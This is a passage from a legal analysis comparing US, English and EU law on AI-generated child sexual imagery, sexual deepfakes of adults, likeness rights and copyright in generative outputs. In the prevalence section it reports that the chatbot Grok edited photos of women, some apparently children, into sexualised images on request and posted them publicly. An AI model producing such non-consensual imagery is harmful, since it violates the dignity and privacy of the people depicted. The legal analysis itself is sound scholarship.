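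Generative AI has also changed who can use the defence. Defendants rarely succeeded with it before. Now someone who generated a picture himself may have the prompt, the model and the settings on his computer, and can perhaps reproduce the picture in front of an expert. Someone who downloaded the same picture from a stranger may have no idea how it was made. The defence may therefore be easier for the maker than for the recipient, even though the law is meant to discourage production.

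A House bill, the Protecting Our Children in an AI World Act of 2025, would abolish the defence. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to the National Association of Attorneys General. Without the defence, the clause would depend only on what the picture shows, and it would punish people for non-obscene pictures that involved no child, which *Ashcroft* forbids.

Alaska's production-based statute has the opposite weakness. Gray points out that under a 2009 Alaska decision, a man who believes his pictures show real children has not committed the offence of possession if they turn out to be virtual. The scholar Timothy Perla suggested prosecuting such a man for attempted possession. This would not require a ban on virtual images, but prosecutors would have to prove what the man believed.

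England adopted a test of appearance earlier and without the defence. The Protection of Children Act 1978 originally covered indecent photographs of children. Parliament added "pseudo-photographs" in 1994, with effect from February 1995. A pseudo-photograph is an image, "whether made by computer-graphics or otherwise howsoever", that appears to be a photograph. The court treats the image as showing a child if that is the predominant impression, even if some of the physical features are an adult's. Proof that the child never existed is not a defence.

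The English test at first excluded some images made from photographs. In *Goodland v DPP* (2000), the High Court held that pieces of two photographs taped together were not a pseudo-photograph, because nobody would take the result for a single photograph, although a photocopy of it might have qualified. In 2008 Parliament extended the Act to tracings and other images derived from photographs, whatever they look like. This extension depends on how the image was made, since prosecutors have to prove that it came from a photograph.

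### Sexual images of children in any style

Even with that extension, the 1978 Act did not cover drawings from imagination. Section 62 of the Coroners and Justice Act 2009, in force since April 2010, fills this gap by making it an offence to possess a "prohibited image" of a child. Mai and colleagues note that the offence covers cartoons, illustrations, animations and AI-generated images that are not realistic.

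The test has three parts. The image must be pornographic, meaning it is reasonable to assume that someone produced it solely or principally for sexual arousal. It must show a sexual act on the Act's list or focus on particular parts of a child's body. It must also be "grossly offensive, disgusting or otherwise of an obscene character". The child may be imaginary. Parliament excluded indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs to avoid overlap with the older, more severe law that covers them. The maximum sentence for possession is five years for a pseudo-photograph and three for a prohibited image.

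English law thus uses realism to decide which offence applies and how severe it is, while American law uses it partly to decide whether there is an offence. Under English law, a lifelike picture need only be "indecent", which can include an erotic pose, but a cartoon must be pornographic and extremely offensive. This higher threshold protects some drawings that would be illegal as photographs. It also makes the offence harder to identify just by looking at the picture, because jurors have to judge offensiveness and infer a purpose. If the image belongs to a series, they may have to consider the rest of the series, so a scene in a long comic could have a different legal status from the same drawing saved by itself.

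### Obscenity and the case of Eddie Seaton

The First Amendment would not allow Congress to copy the English offence word for word, but it does allow a ban on distributing obscenity. Section 1466A, the 2003 statute under which prosecutors charged Anderegg, covers "a visual depiction of any kind, including a drawing, cartoon, sculpture, or painting" if it shows a minor engaging in sexually explicit conduct and is obscene. Prosecutors need not prove that the minor exists.

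The section's second branch covers pictures that appear to show a minor engaging in certain sexual acts and lack serious value. It omits two of the three parts of the *Miller* test, community standards and patent offensiveness. In *United States v. Handley* (2008), a federal trial court in Iowa held that this omission made the branch unconstitutional. The branch that requires obscenity is much less vulnerable to constitutional challenge.

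That branch can cover anime, as Eddie Seaton's case shows. Officers searching his computer in Arkansas found three anime images and deleted files of real child abuse material. A jury convicted him of receiving obscene images of children and, on a separate count, of possessing the real material. He appealed, arguing that the obscenity statute was unconstitutional as applied to anime because no real child was involved. The Eighth Circuit rejected this argument in *United States v. Eddie Seaton* on October 24, 2025. The three judges reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children are real or fictional, and that the law in *Ashcroft* had not required the images to be obscene.

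In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to hear the case. They argue that an obvious cartoon cannot be obscene under the First Amendment when no child took part in making it. This argument looks weak, because obscenity law has never depended on harm to participants, and even a novel about imaginary adults can be obscene. They have a better argument in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974), where the Supreme Court held that the film *Carnal Knowledge* was not obscene even though a jury had found that it was. Some material is therefore too mild for any jury to find obscene, though the Eighth Circuit thought a reasonable jury could find these images obscene.

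On March 27, the Solicitor General waived the government's right to respond to the petition unless the Court requested a response (Sauer, *Waiver*, 2026). The Eighth Circuit's decision is unpublished, so it does not bind later panels of that court, but it follows a published 2019 decision on the same statute.

The reasoning in *Anderegg* might not have helped Seaton, because it protects only possession at home and the jury convicted Seaton of receiving the images. In *United States v. Yener*, investigators found AI-generated images on phones that the defendant had with him at a diner and in a storage unit. In January 2026, a federal judge in Florida followed the reasoning of the *Anderegg* trial court but refused to dismiss the charge, because a phone outside the home does not itself count as a home.

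The Senate passed the ENFORCE Act in December 2025, and the bill was awaiting action in the House in August 2026. It would apply to Section 1466A offences several consequences that already follow a child pornography conviction, including registration as a sex offender, but would not change the definition of the offence.

### Why nobody can read obscenity off the image

The *Miller* test requires a jury to consider "the work, taken as a whole", and an image file may be only part of a work. The same drawing could be a loose file in a folder or one panel of a serious graphic novel about abuse, in which case the jurors would have to consider the whole book.

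The jurors would also have to decide whether the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work appeals to a "prurient", or shameful and unhealthy, interest in sex. Those standards vary between places and change over time. The jurors cannot use local standards to decide the separate question of whether the work has serious value, and they may need to hear from critics or scientists. An appeals court then considers only whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. Two juries could therefore disagree about the same file without either making a legal error.

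Skala's two identical files had different legal status because of their histories. Under obscenity law, two copies of a file with the same history can also differ in legal status, because one is in Arkansas and the other in New York, or because one is inside a book. A platform's classifier therefore cannot determine from the pixels that an image is obscene, although it can pick out images that a jury would probably find obscene.

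English law on indecent photographs comes much closer to a test based only on what the picture shows. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Graham-Kerr* (1988) that the photographer's motive and the circumstances in which the photograph was taken do not affect whether it is indecent. Jurors must still judge the picture against a standard of decency.

### The European Union

A 2011 EU directive requires member states to criminalise sexual material involving children, which it defines to include "realistic images" of a child and pictures of any person "appearing to be a child". Member states may exempt pictures of someone who looked like a child but was an adult. They may also exempt people who make realistic images and keep them solely for their own use, provided that they use no pictures of real or apparent children to make them and there is no risk of the images spreading.

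The private-use exception resembles the result in *Anderegg*, but legislators chose it and can remove it. It also depends on how the image was made, so a person who used an image generator would have to consider what was in its training data. The drafters could hardly have had this in mind in 2011.

In February 2024 the European Commission proposed a new directive to replace the old one (a "recast"). The proposal would expand "realistic images" to "realistic images, reproductions or representations", to cover deepfakes and AI-generated material more clearly. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position in December 2024. The European Parliament adopted its own in June 2025, and the two then began to negotiate a final text. A new directive would still leave each country to change its own criminal law.

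### US state laws

The National Association of Attorneys General reported that at least 30 states had amended their child pornography statutes by July 2026 to expressly cover AI-generated content. Other counts differ because they include different laws. *How Maine is wading into the regulation of explicit AI-generated images* (Davis, 2026) cites the tracking firm MultiState, which in January counted 28 states that had banned creating such material. Ballotpedia's *Deepfake policy in the United States, 2019–Present* gives 46 for the same month, but includes laws on sexual deepfakes of adults. In 2021, Gray found only 15 states that explicitly banned morphed images of children.

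Most of the new statutes define the imagery by both how it looks and how it was made. Alabama and Arkansas cover pictures created or altered "by digital, computer generated, or other means" that are "virtually indistinguishable" from an actual minor. The words "other means" cover almost any method, so the picture's appearance decides the case. California uses the looser phrase "what appears to be a person under 18". This is close to the federal wording that the Supreme Court struck down in 2002, so prosecutors can safely use it only against images that are obscene or otherwise unprotected. California's law has changed considerably since 2011, when a state appeals court held that a morphed image fell outside it because no child had taken part.

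North Carolina's statute covers computer-generated pictures if a reasonable person would believe they show an identifiable individual. The National Association of Attorneys General considers this similar in substance to Alabama's standard, but the two could produce different results. A lifelike face that belongs to nobody might convince a viewer that it showed an actual child, which would satisfy Alabama's test, even if the viewer couldn't identify anyone. Texas and Wyoming also regulate the development of the systems that make the images.

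### Five hard cases

The table shows the results of applying the four tests to five pictures, assuming each is sexual enough to meet the relevant threshold. It does not account for the constitutional protection for possession at home.

| Picture | Identifiable child (US) | Photographic appearance (US and England) | Prohibited image (England) | Obscenity (US) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartoon of an imaginary child | No | No | Yes | Yes, if a jury finds it obscene |
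| Photorealistic image of a nonexistent child | No | England: yes. US: yes, unless the defendant proves that no real minor was involved | No, because the pseudo-photograph offence applies | Yes, if a jury finds it obscene |
| Photograph of an adult who looks young | No | England: no. US: yes on the wording, but proof of the adult's age is a defence | Uncertain, because the test is the impression of age but Parliament was mainly concerned with drawings | Uncertain under Section 1466A, but general obscenity law may apply |
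| Altered picture of a real child | Yes, if the child is recognisable | England: yes. US: yes, if it is lifelike | No, because the photograph offences apply | Yes, if a jury finds it obscene |
| Real abuse photograph made to look generated | Yes, if the child is still recognisable | England: yes, if it is lifelike or provably derived from a photograph. US: yes, if it is lifelike | Yes, if it looks drawn and nobody can prove where it came from | Yes, if a jury finds it obscene |

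England's test of appearance spares courts from asking whether a child was abused, but they still have to ask whether a camera was involved when an image may show an adult who looks young. If the image is a genuine photograph, the court considers the person's actual age, so a picture of a 19-year-old is lawful if the evidence shows that she was 19. If it is a pseudo-photograph, there is no actual age to consider, so the court goes by the impression the image gives. A generator could therefore produce a file identical to the lawful photograph, and that file could be illegal.

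A test of appearance works better than a production-based one when a real abuse photograph has been disguised as synthetic. The Senate committee in 2003 was already worried about people altering real pictures so that the children looked computer-generated. If the altered picture is still lifelike, an American defendant cannot escape conviction merely by suggesting that it is synthetic, because he has to prove it. If it looks like a cartoon, the production-based clause still applies in principle, but the prosecutor has to trace the picture to a real child. If the prosecutor cannot do that and the child is unrecognisable, only obscenity law remains.

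English and US law differ most on photorealistic images of children who do not exist. Such an image is illegal in England if it is indecent, but in the United States a defendant who can prove how he made it is liable only if it is obscene.

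## Intimate images: from leaked recordings to fabricated likenesses

Most sexual pictures of adults are legal, so legislators could not protect adults by banning a type of picture, as they had for children. They relied instead on the privacy of the person shown. In the typical case, a man posted a private recording of a former partner. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) records that US states adopted various laws against this over the preceding twelve years, and that in 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue in federal court.

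According to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026), an ex-boyfriend leaked an explicit video of Paris Hilton when she was 19, and she says that more than 100,000 sexually explicit deepfakes of her now exist online. The leaked video showed something private that had happened, whereas a deepfake is an AI-made picture or recording that appears to show a real person doing something they never did.

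### What the older offence required

The U.S. Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) treats authentic and fabricated images separately, so its provisions on authentic images are a recent version of the older offence. If the person shown is an adult, prosecutors must prove that she is identifiable and that the defendant knowingly published the picture online. They must show that he knew, or had reason to know, that someone took or obtained it in circumstances where she could reasonably expect privacy. They must also prove that she did not voluntarily expose "what is depicted" in a public or commercial setting, that what is depicted is not a matter of public concern, and that the defendant intended or caused harm.

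Suppose someone takes a photograph of a clothed woman from her public profile and uses software to turn it into a lifelike nude. Nobody has ever photographed her undressed. The privacy element fails because the only real photograph is one she chose to publish. It is unclear what it would mean for her to have exposed "what is depicted", since the body in the picture isn't hers, and viewers don't learn a secret about her. Consent and harm still make sense, but consent now concerns the use of her likeness rather than the release of a recording.

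A photograph shows a particular person even if nobody recognises her. A generated nude depicts a particular person only because it resembles her, its maker started from her photograph, or someone attached her name to it. Older laws used identifiability mainly to show that publication could hurt the victim, but for a fabricated image it is needed to establish that there is a victim at all.

England's 2015 offence of disclosing private sexual photographs excluded any picture that was private or sexual only because someone had altered it. The 2022 US civil law on intimate images doesn't mention digital alteration, and the Congressional Research Service considers it unsettled whether victims of deepfakes can sue under it.

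### The Take It Down Act

President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025. It defines a fabricated image, or *digital forgery*, as an intimate picture of an identifiable person, made by technological means, that a reasonable person viewing it as a whole would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction of the individual". The definition combines a victim-based test with an output-based one.

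For pictures of adults, the drafters replaced the expectation of privacy with a requirement that the victim did not consent to publication. They left the other elements almost unchanged, including the one about whether the victim voluntarily exposed "what is depicted", which is poorly suited to forgeries. If a court takes that phrase to mean the victim's body, the Act may not protect people who have appeared nude in films. If it means the particular scene, the requirement has no effect, because nobody can have exposed a scene that never took place.

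A defendant who meant no harm can still be guilty if the victim suffers psychological, financial or reputational harm. When the victim is a minor, prosecutors don't have to prove harm, but they must prove an intent to abuse, humiliate, harass or degrade the child, or to arouse someone sexually. The maximum sentence for publishing a real or forged picture is two years if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a minor. Congress treated forgeries as less serious only for threats. Threatening to publish a forgery of an adult carries up to 18 months, compared with two years for an authentic picture.

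The Act covers publication and threats to publish, so someone who makes a forgery and keeps it to himself commits no offence under it. Congress did not define "publish", and the Congressional Research Service notes that a court might not apply the word to a picture sent to one person by direct message. The Service also identifies a possible gap in the separate rule that platforms must remove intimate images within 48 hours of a victim's request. That rule refers only to "intimate visual depictions", whereas the criminal provisions also mention forgeries. The rule is probably best read as covering both, because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction.

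The Justice Department seized domains in June 2026 that it accused of publishing forged sexual images without consent, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison that September for crimes that included real and AI-generated explicit images and threats of violence to numerous victims. The Take It Down Act's maximum for a single publication is three years, so most of that sentence must reflect other counts. The case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat someone who shared one picture and labelled it as fake.

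### The DEFIANCE bill

The U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a version that Senator Durbin proposed as an amendment to a defence bill, would let victims sue over more than publication. It has the same requirement that the picture be indistinguishable from an authentic one, and adds that the picture must be one that "falsely represents" either the person or the content that makes it intimate. The next clause provides that a label or context showing the picture to be fake makes no difference. "Falsely" must therefore mean that the picture shows something that did not happen, rather than that it deceives anyone.

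Under this text, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly disclosed a forgery, solicited and received one, or produced or possessed one with intent to disclose it. She could also sue someone who produced a forgery even without intent to disclose it, if the maker knew, or recklessly disregarded, that she did not consent and that making it harmed her or was likely to. She could claim her actual losses or a fixed sum of $150,000, which rises to $250,000 if the conduct is connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment.

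The Senate passed its own version on January 13, 2026. Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), a summary on a site that tracks politicians' positions, matches the 2025 text on labels, production and damages. The House had not voted by late November. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, warns in *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start over if the House does not vote before it breaks in December.

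### British and European offences

English law on intimate images is based on consent and does not mention forgery. Since January 31, 2024, the amended *Sexual Offences Act 2003* has made it an offence to share, without consent, a photograph or film that "shows, or appears to show" another person in an intimate state. The basic offence does not require harm or an intent to cause harm, but a defendant who reasonably believed that the person consented is not guilty. More serious offences apply if the defendant intended to cause alarm, distress or humiliation, or shared the image for someone's sexual gratification.

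The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 added offences of creating a "purported intimate image" and of requesting one. According to the solicitor Helen Holder, such an image must appear to be, or to include, a photograph or film of the person, without consisting only of a real one. It must also appear to be of an adult and show the person in an intimate state. The creation offence therefore doesn't cover a genuine photograph, which is nearly the reverse of the 2015 rule.

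Making the picture is an offence even if the maker shows it to nobody and means no harm. This area of law began with leaked recordings, but under Part 1 of the 2003 Act, *Sexual Offences*, it is now also an offence to request an image, even if nobody makes it. A defendant accused of requesting one can try to prove that he had a reasonable excuse. Another provision, *Purported intimate image generators*, is aimed at people who make or supply the tools.

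EU Directive 2024/1385, on violence against women, gives member states until June 2027 to criminalize producing or altering material and then making it accessible to the public, if it makes someone appear "engaged in sexually explicit activities" without their consent and is likely to cause serious harm. States may also punish creation alone or sharing among a few friends, but the directive does not require it. The clause on manipulated material leaves out a person's "intimate parts", which the directive's general clause on sharing intimate material mentions. A fabricated nude of someone standing still may therefore fall outside the manipulation clause, in which case a prosecutor would have to persuade a court that the general clause applies to fabrications.

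| Law | Fabricated images it covers | Does it reach creation alone? | Intent or harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, adults | Indistinguishable from an authentic picture of an identifiable person | No | Intent to harm, or actual harm |
| Take It Down Act, minors | The same | No | Intent to abuse, humiliate, harass, degrade or arouse |
| DEFIANCE bill (civil) | The same, if the picture "falsely represents" the person or the intimate content | Yes | For production alone, harm or likely harm that the maker knew of or recklessly disregarded |
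| England, sharing | Appears to be a photograph or film of a person in an intimate state | No | None for the basic offence |
| England, creating or requesting | The same, if the person appears to be an adult | Yes | None |
| EU directive | Makes a person appear engaged in sexually explicit activities | No | Likely serious harm |

### Prevalence and the Grok episode

Umbach, Henry and colleagues surveyed more than 16,000 people in ten countries for *Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (2024). About 2.2% said they had been victims of deepfake pornography, and 1.8% admitted to victimising someone else. Victimisation appears to be more common among the young. In a 2025 survey by Thorn, a child-safety organisation, about one in 17 Americans aged 13 to 20 said that someone had made a deepfake nude of them. Both victimisation figures leave out people who don't know about the fakes because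 the maker has kept them private.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to edit photographs of women so that they appeared in bikinis or less. Grok often posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised pictures in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. Its researchers counted pictures by what they showed, including people in swimwear, so the estimate does not measure how many pictures showed real people who had not consented.

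The British Parliament had passed the creation offence the previous summer, but the government had not brought it into force. Mills & Reeve, a law firm, therefore disputes the impression that lawmakers had failed to anticipate the problem. According to *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiggin, the controversy prompted ministers to act. They signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on January 15, and the offence took effect on February 6.

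The bikini pictures also raised a problem of definition. English law can treat a person in underwear as being in an intimate state, but the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* makes some allowance for what is "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", and people wear bikinis on beaches. It is unclear how a court should treat a photo of a woman in her office that has been altered to show her in a bikini. US federal law is narrower and requires uncovered private parts or sexual activity, so many of the pictures that caused the outcry would not have met its threshold.

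### Sobel's argument

In *A Real Account of Deep Fakes* (2026), Benjamin Sobel, whose work Judge Lee quoted in *Anderegg*, argues in four steps that American legislators have banned one thing while describing another.

The typical law covers pictures that deceive nobody, even though statutes use terms that suggest the wrong is deception, such as "forgeries", "false" images and pictures "indistinguishable" from authentic ones. Jacob Noti-Victor, who reviewed an earlier version of Sobel's article for Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss scholarship, lists the features that Sobel found in many state and federal laws. These laws prohibit distributing a lifelike picture of an identifiable person. They do not require an intent to deceive or harm, and a disclaimer is no defence. The Take It Down Act is unusual in requiring intended or actual harm, but it doesn't require deception either.

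Sobel then compares these laws with the existing civil wrongs that protect reputation and privacy. Defamation requires a false statement that purports to be fact, so a clear disclaimer on a deepfake usually defeats the claim. The privacy claim for disclosure requires true information, and the claim for "false light" requires an offensive falsehood. In a 2024 draft, Sobel wrote that the typical deepfake law covers material that "neither discloses true facts nor asserts false ones". The closest match is appropriation, the unauthorised use of someone's identity, although it generally requires that the defendant gained some advantage. Sobel concludes that deepfake laws punish the most offensive kind of appropriation, making lifelike pornography out of another person's likeness.

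The third step distinguishes records from depictions. Sobel draws on the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished an *index*, a sign that points to something real, as a photograph does, from an *icon*, which only resembles its subject, as a drawing does. A deepfake is an icon that looks like an index. The main reason for banning leaked recordings is that they expose real private moments, and that reason doesn't automatically justify banning pictures of moments that never occurred.

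Sobel reasons that if neither the disclosure of a truth nor the assertion of a falsehood explains the ban, then legislators are banning certain depictions because they are outrageous. That groups deepfake laws with bans on flag burning, and American courts are hostile to such laws. In *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell* (1988), the Supreme Court refused to let a preacher recover damages for a crude sexual parody, partly because it found "outrageousness" too subjective a standard. Courts have also generally refused to punish people for written sexual fantasies about real people, however disturbing. A state that bans a labelled deepfake has to explain why a picture is different from a story when neither claims to report a real event.

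The theory affects which constitutional test applies. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the state's law on leaked images in *People v. Austin* (2019) under intermediate scrutiny, a fairly lenient test. It reasoned that the law depended on how the defendant had acquired and published the image rather than on its content. Whether something is a digital forgery depends very much on its content, so a state defending a deepfake law would probably face strict scrutiny. The state could still win, since the Vermont Supreme Court upheld a law on leaked images under strict scrutiny in 2019, and the Eighth Circuit did the same for a morphed image of a child in *Anderson*. But the Vermont case concerned real private images and *Anderson* concerned a child, so neither settles the question for a labelled fake of an adult.

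Sobel also accuses courts of avoiding the question by treating fictional pictures as factual records. The Eighth Circuit's "lasting record" reasoning in *Bach* fits this complaint. Sobel nevertheless thinks legislators are right to target pornographic deepfakes, because the pictures do harm whether or not anyone believes them. He objects to the statutes' vocabulary of facts, which makes them ambiguous and hides what the state has to justify.

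English legislators have already gone further in punishing the misuse of pictures. A recent schedule, *Offences relating to semen-defaced images, intimate photographs or films and voyeurism*, includes an offence of sharing a defaced image. Such an image misleads nobody about its subject, so the wrong lies entirely in the degrading use of the picture.

### Privacy and dignity

Keren-Paz (2025), in *Pornographic Deep Fakes*, argues that privacy covers false information as well as true. He compares a private subject to a gene and the possible claims about it to the gene's variants. If the subject is private, so is every claim about it. A woman's naked body is private, so any picture that purports to show it intrudes on her privacy, even if the picture is wrong.

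His best argument for this concerns lawsuits. Suppose someone threatens to tell a young man's religious family that he is gay. If privacy law covered only true claims and defamation law only false ones, he would have to establish in court whether he was gay in order to stop people discussing it. A woman would likewise have to establish whether a nude picture of her was accurate. English courts already allow privacy claims over false information, and Moosavian argues that extending the privacy tort from false text to false pictures is therefore a "logical necessity".

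This works well for fakes that viewers believe. It is harder to apply to a labelled fake, whose viewers know they have learned nothing about the woman's body, and Keren-Paz defends that extension only provisionally. He relies partly on psychological research in which the sentence "Jeanie did not slap her little brother" damaged Jeanie's reputation about as much as the accusation itself. He also cites a survey in which people judged even labelled deepfakes blameworthy and harmful. Another of his examples is the Indian journalist Rana Ayyub, who could tell that a pornographic video with her face was not of her. The video spread widely amid a campaign of harassment, and she went to hospital with heart palpitations and anxiety and later censored what she wrote online. Her case is good evidence that victims suffer even when they know a picture is false, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a label,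 since many of the people who shared the video may have believed it.

Keren-Paz would judge satire case by case, weighing privacy against free expression. In 2015, a leaflet for a rock concert showed the Israeli politician Ayelet Shaked half-undressed, wearing an armband that somewhat resembled a swastika. He considers the armband fair political comment, if vile, but the sexualised image unfair because it had nothing to do with her conduct. English judges are used to weighing interests this way, but after *Falwell* an American judge would have much less freedom to do it. The privacy account therefore leaves Sobel's constitutional problem largely unsolved.

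On dignity-based accounts, the wrong is using a person's likeness for sex without her consent. The findings in the U.S. Senate text of the DEFIANCE Act reflect this view, describing victims as losing "control over their likeness and identity" and stating that labeling an image as fake does not reduce the harm. Like the dignity argument about morphed images of children, this view makes disclaimers irrelevant and can justify punishing creation alone. The scholars Clare McGlynn and Rüya Tuna Toparlak want creation to be a crime whether or not the victim knows about it.

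Keren-Paz disagrees with them on this point. He regards a fake made only for the maker's own use as a form of fantasy that the state should leave alone, but he would hold the maker strictly liable if the picture ever got out. He compares this liability to the old English rule about a landowner whose reservoir floods his neighbour. In *Deepfakes, Pornography and Consent*, Benn discusses philosophers' dispute over whether a private fake wrongs anyone. Appealing to dignity does not refute Sobel, because anyone who defends the laws on this ground accepts that they ban the depiction itself. Dignity does give the state an interest to put forward under strict scrutiny, though the state would still have to explain why that interest covers lifelike pictures but not drawings or prose.

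### Four hard cases

| Picture | Take It Down Act | DEFIANCE text | England | Keren-Paz's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelike fake with a clear label | Probably covered | Covered expressly | Probably covered | Liability |
| Accidental lookalike | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Uncertain | Liability, even without fault |
| Unmistakable drawing of a real person | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Liability, subject to free expression |
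| Body without a face | Covered if another feature identifies the person | The same, or if accompanying information does | Covered if it appears to show the person | Liability if viewers take it to be the person |

Under the Take It Down Act, a label may affect whether an image is covered, because a reasonable person must view the depiction "as a whole". A caption below the picture is arguably separate from it, but a large watermark across the picture is part of it, and a defendant could argue that nobody would confuse the result with an authentic photograph. If that argument succeeded, anyone could avoid the law by adding a watermark, which is presumably why the DEFIANCE Act rules it out.

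An accidental lookalike is a picture of an imaginary person who happens to resemble a real one. In *O'Shea v MGN* (2001), a woman sued for defamation because she resembled the model in a pornographic advertisement, and the English High Court rejected her claim on grounds of free expression. Keren-Paz distinguishes that case because the model was real and had agreed to appear, whereas a generated picture does not truly depict anyone. He would make the publisher liable even without fault, which would be harsh, since almost any generated face will resemble somebody and a publisher has no way of checking. A deliberate lookalike is an easier case because the maker had a real person in mind, though the required degree of resemblance is still unclear.

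The drawing is the hardest case to reconcile with the reasons for these laws. If labeling a fake makes no difference because the image humiliates its subject even when viewers know it isn't real, a skilled pencil drawing of the same scene could be just as humiliating. Requiring realism may still be a sensible compromise. It protects political cartoons from prosecution, and lifelike fakes are easier to mass-produce and more likely to pass as real once someone removes the label.

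When an intimate image shows no face, it can be unclear whether it legally identifies anyone. The Take It Down Act requires that a person's "face, likeness, or other distinguishing characteristic" appear in connection with the picture, and gives a unique birthmark as an example, so a name in the caption may not be enough. The DEFIANCE text covers people whom viewers can identify from accompanying information, which would include a name. But if the body is generated and has no distinctive feature, only the caption makes it a picture of a particular person, and someone could reuse the same file with a different name.

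A face swap can have two victims. The woman whose face appears has a claim under the new laws. The body may come from a real private photograph of another woman. The older laws addressed the exposure of such photographs, but she may have no claim because nobody can identify her.

### Likeness rights beyond sexual images

If the wrong is using someone's likeness without permission, it can extend beyond sexual images. The NO FAKES bill would give Americans a right over realistic digital replicas of their voice and appearance. Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026) reports that the bill cleared the committee on June 18, 2026, and would require platforms to remove replicas not licensed by the person portrayed. A few senators raised First Amendment concerns but thought they could resolve them before a full Senate vote, according to Law360's *Bill For AI Deepfake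 Reporting System Clears Senate Panel*.

Licensing makes this right resemble property, which people can sign away. In The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Who Will Own Your Digital Twin?*, the law professor Jennifer Rothman warns that a person's replica could appear "in pornographic contexts" that the person did not really know they had authorised. The Take It Down Act is more protective, because consent to creating an intimate image does not count as consent to publishing it. In *Reframing Deepfakes*, Rothman observes that lawmakers and scholars have mostly classified deepfakes by the context in which they appear. A broad licence shows the weakness of that approach, since someone could use the same permission to make an advertisement or pornography.

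In 2025, the Danish government proposed adding a similar right to copyright law. People could demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, and the protection would last for 50 years after death. They would not have to prove that the imitation was sexual, harmful or deceptive. Someone might therefore need a colleague's consent to post a friendly AI video of him singing at a retirement party. Because the rule would be so broad, much of the protection for free speech would have to come from its exceptions for parody and satire.

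## Copyright infringement when no one can trace the copying

Copyright infringement depends on how one work came to resemble another. In *Feist v. Rural* (1991), the US Supreme Court imagined two poets who have never heard of each other and happen to write identical poems. Neither has copied, so neither infringes, and each can own the copyright in his own poem. If a third person copies the first poet's page, only the first poet can sue, even though all three texts are identical. *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models* (Vyas, Kakade and Barak, 2023) quotes *Feist* alongside a 1970 ruling that the similarity "must have been caused by" the defendant's copying. Skala had this kind of rule in mind when he wrote about Colour, and applying it requires someone to find out where the words came from.

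### Access, similarity and independent creation

Claimants rarely have direct evidence of copying, so they usually prove it by showing access and substantial similarity. *Access* means a reasonable opportunity to see or hear the work. The defendant can answer with evidence of independent creation, which is a complete defence.

Courts differ on how to test similarity. Lemley and Cooper describe the Ninth Circuit's two-part test, which compares the works objectively and then considers how an audience would respond to them. Only similarity in expression counts, so a rival may use the cooking method in a cookbook but not its text and pictures.

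Proof that a defendant had access to a work was useful evidence of copying when few people could have seen the work, as with an unpublished manuscript. The internet had weakened that evidence even before generative AI. In *Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin* (2020), a dispute over the opening of "Stairway to Heaven", the Ninth Circuit remarked that online distribution had diluted the idea of access. It also abandoned its "inverse ratio rule", which let a claimant with strong proof of access show less similarity. If that rule had survived, a developer who trained a model on most of the public web would have faced the lowest similarity standard for nearly every work on it.

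For such a model, access is close to automatic for anything that was online before training. Access therefore no longer helps a court distinguish copying from coincidence, because the model had access to the claimant's photograph and to a million others like it. Similarity can mislead too, as Dai and Gifford's experiments showed. A court that infers copying from access and similarity will in practice rely almost entirely on similarity, so the test will have become largely output-based even though nobody decided to change it.

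### The user who has never seen the work

Suppose a novelist asks a chatbot for a paragraph, receives a passage from a book she has never heard of, and publishes it. She resembles Hand's imaginary poet, who wrote Keats's ode without ever having read it, but she probably can't use his defence because, as Cohen (2025) points out in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, she had access to the book through the model.

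The novelist's ignorance isn't much of a defense either. US courts generally apply strict liability to direct infringement, so a person can infringe without knowing it, although innocence may reduce the damages. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison had subconsciously copied the melody of "He's So Fine" for "My Sweet Lord". Harrison had heard the earlier song and could have searched his memory for it, but the novelist has no such memory. Cohen notes that users have no feasible general way to check whether an output infringes.

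Some legal scholars would excuse her. They rely on a 1995 case about an internet provider, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom*, which required "some element of volition or causation" for direct liability. On that view, the company that trained the model on the book caused the copying, and the novelist merely received the result. To decide whether that is right, a court has to determine where the copying took place. Claimants have pointed to three places: the training, the model itself, and the output.

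### Copying during training

Copying is easiest to find in training, because a developer has to copy works to train on them. American cases about training therefore mostly concern *fair use*, a defence that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the defendant took and the effect on the market for it.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed books and downloaded more than seven million pirated ones. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books and scanning the purchased ones were fair use, but that keeping the pirated copies in a permanent central library was not. The authors had not alleged that Claude's answers to users copied their books.

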